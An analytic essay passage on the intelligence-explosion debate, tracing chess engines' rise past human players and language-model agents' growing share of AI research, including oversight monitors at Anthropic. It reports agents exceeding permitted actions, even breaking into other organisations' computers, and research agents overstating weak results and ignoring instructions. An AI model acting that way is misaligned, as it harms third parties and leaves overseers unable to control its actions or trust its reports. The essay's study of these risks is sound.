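Jackson's test for a singularity was a loss of human control, while Altman counts the gradual arrival of powerful AI as the singularity, even if people remain in charge and daily life seems normal. By Altman's definition, almost any impressive new system could confirm that the singularity has begun, so his claim is hard to refute but much less informative than Vinge's or Good's.

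### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad disputes the premise that Altman and Mowshowitz share. He is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they will then improve themselves until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth might be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take 20 years.

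Believers in a fast explosion therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. But what counts as extraordinary depends on the comparison. No modern economy is known to have had its growth rate rise a hundredfold, but if Hanson is right, this has happened twice to the world economy.

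Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort this took rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had assumed that this effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad also points out that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available.

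The usual reply is that the number of researchers could grow too, if machines do the research. As Thorstad acknowledges, Roodman and other modellers already include the growing difficulty of research, and some of their models still explode. The result depends on whether the machines' capacity for research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose that each time machine ability doubles, the machines can do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes four years, the next takes three and the one after that two and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings take 16 years in total. If the next doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

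The figures for chips suggest that difficulty need not rise very quickly. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, so if effort rose eighteenfold, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the last. If a doubling in computing power let machines do more than 14 per cent more useful research, progress in chips could speed up. Difficulty seems to have risen much faster for drugs. Nobody knows which field AI research resembles more, although researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to AI research.

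Thorstad doubts that computing power turns into intelligence at anything like that rate. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

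This is good evidence that more computing power alone brings shrinking returns. But whether performance rises in a straight line can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises steadily by 400 points a decade, the player's odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same grow tenfold each decade. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, neither side can say exactly what kind of growth would count as an explosion. Thorstad partly concedes this when he asks believers in the singularity to say what they are measuring.

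The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a research project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days for an experiment that cannot be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects that some steps cannot be sped up, because better hardware requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy. This is a strong reason to doubt that intelligence could explode within hours or days. However, a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one, as Altman imagined.

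Physical limits will also eventually end any period of growth. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. But Chalmers had already accepted that such limits exist, and saw no reason to think human brains were anywhere near them.

Thorstad therefore has a good case against confident forecasts of runaway growth, but a weaker one against a large, limited acceleration. He writes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Suppose AI research sped up tenfold for three years and then returned to its old pace. The curve would never approach infinity, and Thorstad would be right that there was no intelligence explosion, but governments, schools and employers would have had three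 years to adjust to what would have been thirty years of progress at the old pace.

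## Chess from assisted players to engines alone

Chess is one of the few kinds of thinking in which machines first helped people and then did better without them. Because its rules and scoring are exact, we can track how strong the machines became and how much the people working with them still added.

### From beginner to beyond the champion

The Elo system rates chess players by their results against one another. The gap between two ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player will take over many games, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half:

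expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76 a game, and a player rated 400 points above has about 0.91. A beginner has a rating of around 800, an average player about 1500 and a professional at least 2200. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, in 2014.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, though the figure is poorly sourced. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½, a year after losing to him. One short match doesn't show which was stronger overall, and in 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, another world champion, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz. But in 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above the human record of 2851, set by Kasparov. By July 2020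 the top program was rated 3558.

The ratings from 2006 onwards come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. Adrien (2024) gives a rating of 3586 for the program Stockfish on the association's list. Chessdom's *New record* reports 3707 for Stockfish on a different list, but a rating depends on the opponents a player has faced, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure progress. Comparisons between engines and people are also rough, because they now seldom play each other in serious games.

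Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, equal to four years of progress. It came in 2008, when the Swedish testers introduced faster computers and a much better version of Rybka at about the same time. The best program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so the curve shows no break where machines passed people. More recently, ratings on the Swedish list have hardly risen.

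To the players, the change seemed much quicker. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov writes that matches between people and machines held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong. A steady rise in ratings is enough to explain this. At 45 rating points a year, a program takes about nine years to go from 200 points below the champion to 200 points above, while its expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.76.

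### Players with engines beside them

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered what people and computers could do as partners. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what he called Advanced Chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the program Fritz. In two of the six games, they could also search a database of past games. The match ended 3–3.

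In this kind of chess, a player typically thinks of a plan, checks the moves for blunders on a computer, and then decides what to play. At León, the players therefore supplied most of the strategy and the computers checked for mistakes. The result doesn't show how much the computers helped, since both players had one.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that people could enter with any combination of teammates and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several groups of strong grandmasters took part, but the winners were two American amateurs using three ordinary computers at once. They were good at directing their programs to look deeply into particular positions. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly,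 a strong player with a machine but an inferior process.

The organisers held eight of these freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that "centaurs", teams of a human and an engine, consistently finished first. That is slightly too strong, because an entry based on Hydra won the second tournament. They also describe a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and the same people's results in freestyle.

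If that finding is right, human skill at chess had stopped mattering much by then. Players instead benefited from skill at using chess programs, such as knowing which program to trust and which positions it should analyze further. But the better process in Kasparov's lesson need not come from a person, although the lesson is often quoted as a reason for people to expect a lasting place beside AI. Once an engine is good at deciding which positions need more analysis, its user no longer has to decide.

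### Whether a person still improves an engine

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage in adding a person to an engine. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur, a team of human and engine, came third. Kasparov said that year that a machine with the right operator could still beat the best computers. The tournament is weak evidence against him, since third place in a single event could be bad luck.

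Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the question with simulated teams. They used Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, to stand in for a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, decided which one to play. The team played against Stockfish.

When the partners were of similar strength, the team did better than either partner alone. Maia alone scored 0.40 a game and Leela 0.35, but together they scored about 0.48 when the manager was another version of Stockfish. A manager trained only to learn which partner to rely on in which positions scored 0.54. The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. The gain shrank, and with the two strongest versions neither manager did better than Leela alone.

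The researchers also tried an "oracle", a manager that could use the opponent's own program to simulate how the game would continue after each suggested move. Even in the most unequal team, the oracle found enough good moves from Maia to beat Leela's score. Real players can't consult such an oracle. A weaker partner may therefore have a few valuable ideas, but they help the team only if someone can tell them from the bad ones.

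No people took part in these experiments, and Maia picks the move a human would play only a little more than half the time. A real player can also learn an engine's habits, question its analysis and have it analyze a position again. The results make it plausible that the human contribution fades as engines improve, but they don't measure by how much.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 sets of chess studies published since 2023 and found only seven that directly evaluated how well people and machines complement each other. They also warn that an improvement in a person's play doesn't prove that the team is better than either member alone. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves will play far better than before but still no better than Stockfish.

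### Correspondence chess

The largest body of recent games between engine-assisted players comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. If people could still add much to an engine's play, we would expect the best players to win a fair number of games.

Human players used to make more difference to results in correspondence chess, as Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards finished with two more. In 2017 Edwards could still beat the reigning Russian champion with a new move on turn 12. Programs had missed the move because it seems to lose a piece unless one looks several turns further ahead. Edwards has credited the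 win partly to his opponent's lack of powerful computers, so it may not have been purely human.

In the world final that began in 2020, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn further, but the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He tried another way and drew. His two wins in the event also owed little to human planning. The Spectator attributes one to an opponent's clerical error and the other to a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that player's games and the error, only one of the remaining 120 games ended in an ordinary win.

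Later tournaments have been even closer. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) says that players draw around 98 per cent of games in many events, and describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. In August 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) said that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th world final had finished, all of them drawn. Some of the unfinished games may still produce a winner.

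The high number of draws shows that players with similar engines can seldom beat one another. It is much weaker evidence that the players add nothing, because two people who each improved their engine's play by the same amount would also draw. The starting position also matters, because good play by both sides from a balanced position probably leads to a draw, which leaves little room for anyone to do better. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) records draws in only 47 per cent of games in a match between engines alone, but the organisers had chosen the openings. Correspondence players choose their own and avoid the risky ones.

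A better test would pit a good correspondence player using an engine against the same engine alone. Both sides would need the same hardware and thinking time, and the games would start from a wide range of uneven positions. If the human team scored 55 per cent over a thousand games, the person would be adding about 35 rating points. Correspondence tournaments can't measure this, because everyone in them has an engine. The field is also small, with no more than a few thousand potential players worldwide, according to an ICCF report.

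Together, the freestyle results, the simulations and the draws are fairly strong evidence that a person adds much less to a good engine now than in 2005. The evidence that a person adds nothing is weak, except in endgames with up to seven pieces. Computers have worked out perfect play for all of these positions, so a person cannot improve on their moves.

### Rising strength and a falling contribution

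One way to measure a player's contribution is to subtract the engine's rating from the team's. The engine's contribution is the team's rating minus the player's. The figures below are invented, but they follow the general course of chess since the 1990s.

| Player alone | Engine alone | Team | Added by player | Added by engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 2000 | 2850 | 850 | 50 |
| 2800 | 2800 | 3000 | 200 | 200 |
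| 2800 | 3600 | 3600 | 0 | 800 |

The team gets stronger at every stage, and its rating could rise without a jump. The human player stays as good as ever, but goes from supplying nearly all the team's strength to supplying none. Both can happen at once because the rating measures how well the team plays, regardless of how much the player contributes.

The argument from tools relies on figures like those in the "Team" column. By that measure, the engine has extended the player's abilities more and more, and it is still an extension in Brey's sense because the player uses it to win games. But although the engine improved smoothly, people did not remain as important in chess as before.

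Formal control need not change either. A correspondence player still enters every move and can overrule the engine at any time. But if the engine is nearly always right, a player who often overrules it will lose more games than one who never does. Competition then discourages players from overruling the engine, without any change to the rules.

### Where the comparison stops

Chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, so an engine can play millions of practice games and learn from each result without human judgment. A town deciding whether to build a bypass has no agreed measure of success, because its residents disagree about how much quiet streets are worth compared with shorter journeys. Even if a machine could predict the traffic perfectly, they would still have to weigh the two. People may therefore continue to contribute for longer where they have to decide what they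 want, as well as how to get it.

Human chess has also survived, unlike the work of the horses that motor vehicles displaced. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reported that Carlsen won a new world title in 2026. Although the event was called "freestyle", it was a contest between people, not centaurs. Spectators want to see what people can do, just as they still watch runners even though cars are faster.

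Engines have changed how people play chess. According to TechSpot, the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won a game at the 2024 Candidates Tournament after choosing a move that engines had long rated as inferior. The move took his opponent out of the lines he had prepared and made him think for himself. A slightly worse move can be the better choice against a person, but this gives people a role only in games against other people.

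Chess engines differ from the AI that Good imagined mainly because playing chess better doesn't help anyone build a better engine. Leela does learn from its own games, so stronger play gives it better material to practise on, but people still had to design the program and its training method. Engines got steadily stronger for decades without being able to do any of that design work, so their smooth progress is a poor guide to what would happen if machines could do the research that improves them.

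## Language-model agents and the human part in research

No chess engine took over the research that improves chess engines, but language models have begun to do this kind of work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Agents based on language models write code, run experiments and check results. If these agents need less and less from their users, AI research could become the feedback process that Good described.

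### Whether an agent is still a tool

Andy Clark, who worked with Chalmers on the example of Otto and his notebook, thinks working with AI comes naturally to people. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", meaning ones that combine a brain with resources outside it. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. He is probably right about human nature, but a hybrid system can change a great deal and still be a hybrid. A correspondence chess player and an engine still form a hybrid system, even if the player now adds very little.

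Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that models have no goals of their own and act on goals that people give them. Even an agent's goal has to be stored outside the model, in text that the surrounding software feeds back in at every step. Without the prompt and the software, nothing happens. A model's internal settings also stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing from carrying out a task.

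These facts describe a single model between training runs. They don't rule out self-improvement over several generations, because a company can use one model's work to train the next. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code that improves the systems around them, but point out that people start each round of this work. Those people may still contribute little else to it.

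Which goals people supply also matters. Someone who asks an agent to make a program run faster sets the overall goal, but the agent decides which files to open, what to try first and what to do when it lacks a password. In several cases in 2026, agents went beyond what the people who set their tasks had permitted, sometimes by breaking into other organisations' computers. Nobody intended these steps, so the agents were not extending anyone's intentions when they took them.

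Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the extended mind thesis fits generative AI badly because its defenders had passive objects in mind, such as notebooks. They describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve the shot. The player may stop noticing the racket, as people do with familiar tools. With an ordinary racket, this would suggest that it was responding only to the player. But the smart racket also anticipates the player and changes the stroke too quickly for the player to be fully aware of the change.

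They compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. In their view, working with it is closer to dealing with another person than to using a notebook, though it is not quite either. They coined the word "midtended" for results that lie between what a person intended and what came from outside. For example, a speaker searching for a word to describe a philosopher's prose may accept a colleague's suggestion of "abstruse" and adopt the opinion as their own. An AI that has read the speaker's emails could make the same suggestion.

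This is a good reason to distinguish agents from hammers, whether or not a model wants anything. But a horse also acts with some purpose of its own, although it doesn't propose destinations. An agent that serves someone's purposes is still an extension in Brey's sense.

### What people add to an AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments are too old to be much of a guide to current models, but the pattern resembles what happened in chess.

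A sensible person who overrules a good AI could end up with worse answers than the AI would give alone. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and its user overrules it 12 times, correcting four mistakes and replacing eight right answers with wrong ones. The final score is 86. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the user has to choose more carefully when to overrule it.

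Most figures for technical work instead measure how productive people are with AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times. Anthropic also found that its engineers' daily output of code had risen about eightfold since 2024.

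These figures measure what AI adds to a person's work. Measuring what the person adds to the AI's work would require comparing the pair with the AI working alone. The largest figures are also the least reliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and eight times as much code doesn't necessarily contain eight times as many useful ideas.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. In chess, a 64 per cent score would correspond to a lead of about 100 rating points. The researchers still did at least as well in about a third of cases, so a researcher working with Claude could in principle do better than either alone. As in the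 chess simulations, this would work only if someone could tell which suggestions to follow.

### A steady rise and a late surge

Even if people no longer improve the results, they can still determine how fast the work goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days when people do all of it. Machines then take over half the work and do it 100 times as fast. Their 50 days shrink to half a day, but people still need 50 days for their own half, so the whole project is only about twice as fast. If *a* is the share that machines do, then

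speed = 1/((1 − a) + a/100)

| Share done by machines | Days of human work | Days of machine work | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 0.99 | 50 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 100 |

If machines that work a hundred times as fast as people took over another tenth of the project's original work each year, the project would be twice as fast after five years, nine times as fast after nine, and a hundred times as fast after ten. The jump in the tenth year would occur even if the machines' share rose steadily and the machines got no faster. Unlike a hyperbolic curve, this one has a ceiling, because the work can't go faster than the machines do it.

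If people still do a tenth of the work and machines have already made a project nine times as fast, faster machines hardly help, because even infinitely fast ones would raise the speedup only to ten times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into a textbook example when Claude began to write so much code that human review became the constraint.

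A company in this position can hire more reviewers or let AI review the code as well. The second option is faster and cheaper, but it removes the people who might have noticed a mistake. Human review is often the slow part of a process, so companies in a hurry have a reason to give up oversight even if they think it is important.

The surge at the end depends on several assumptions, including that only human work limits how fast the project can go. A bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, such as ten days of experiments that nobody can speed up, would eliminate the surge. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect.

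The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. When code takes little effort to produce, a team may write programs it once would have thought not worth the trouble, and somebody has to decide which ones to keep. Human work can therefore grow even as machines take over tasks. Finally, the machines' share may not keep rising steadily. If the last tenth of the work is much harder to automate than the rest, progress could stay about nine times as fast for decades.

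### Long tasks and open questions

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Without them, the test can't show how quickly models are improving beyond that length, which seriously limits its use for detecting a break in the rate of improvement.

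People used to have a clear advantage on longer tasks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours. The experts pulled ahead at eight hours, and at 32 they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Cunningham and colleagues report that newer models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a score. The same models often fail at complex debugging. The length of a task therefore seems to matter less than whether the model can get automatic feedback on its progress.

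Much research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions that researchers had spent months answering. Those researchers had submitted their papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not find the answers online. Each agent got the research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers then graded the paper as if they were reviewing it for one.

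The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and they ignored explicit instructions about paper length.

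The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers they ran themselves never recommended acceptance. Many of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched those the human authors made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, also rejected the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and software designed for it. They found nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one system probably doesn't explain them. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better.

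If engineering takes 80 of a project's 100 days, agents that do all of it 100 times as fast would make the whole project nearly five times as fast. People would then spend almost all the remaining time on judgement, such as deciding which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Their guidance to the agents could be brief. A supervisor who told the agent on the second day to return to its first plan and spend the rest of the money might have improved the result considerably. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this because they wanted to see what the agents could do alone.

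### Measuring AI's share at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. The company rates tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the "collaborates" level, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

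The increase was very fast, but the categories may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. An AI that gets steadily better at a task will stay in the "collaborates" category for a while and then move to "leads" all at once. If many tasks cross that line in the same few months, the share in "leads" rises sharply without a jump in the AI's ability. The practical change may still be sudden, as it was when aeroplanes gained enough range to cross the Atlantic.

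Anthropic also produced the ratings itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

If machines did 26 per cent of the work 100 times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The actual gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. If that help doubled the speed of another 64 per cent of the work, research would be about 2.4 times as fast, and most of the gain would come from tasks that people still directed closely. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate why the 26 per cent figure alone is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

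Anthropic's oversight figures show the human part more directly. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that Anthropic analysed. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of the most serious went to people.

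Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. Spending one second on each would take a person nearly 32 years without sleep, so people could hardly check them all directly. People can still decide what the monitors should look for and investigate the worst cases. How much control this gives them depends largely on how often the monitors miss something serious, which the number of blocked actions doesn't measure.

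Outsiders have begun to examine Anthropic's claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't fully check them.

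METR did not settle the matter either, even after seeing the hidden evidence. It writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly unsure what to make of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests of what models can do may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking other figures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise as companies rely less on staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, partly because the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

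### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to make progress keep speeding up, with no growth in the number of researchers or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests into a single score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

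They estimate that a model gains one point on the index when algorithms become about 15 per cent more efficient, meaning that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more effort. If each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive, the better model would supply all the additional effort needed for the next point. Otherwise, people, computers or money would have to make up the difference.

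They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen by an average of about 9 per cent per point. By this estimate, each point provides only about 60 per cent of the gain the next one requires. Todd similarly thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

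The true figure may be lower than 9 per cent, because people probably overstate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than labour. But the most recent gains may have been well above average. If the first eight points had brought no improvement in productivity and the last eight the whole fourfold increase, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the latest gains would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

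Their main estimate also leaves out the revenue from better models. Developers can spend it on more computers and data to build even better models. This loop works more slowly than the one through research, but it could carry progress past the threshold even if better algorithms alone could not.

Computing power could also become the bottleneck. Some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a company that discovers one may have to wait for enough chips to use it. Local opposition to data centres can make the wait longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

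Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which accounts for half the cost. If AI makes one of them almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by about half and then stays there. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the bottleneck is part of the technology rather than the human reviewers. Progress would then slow down until somebody improved the remaining process.

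Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow range of work, such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models might then solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in fields where success is harder to judge. A mathematician could see discovery suddenly speed up while a nurse's working day hardly changed.
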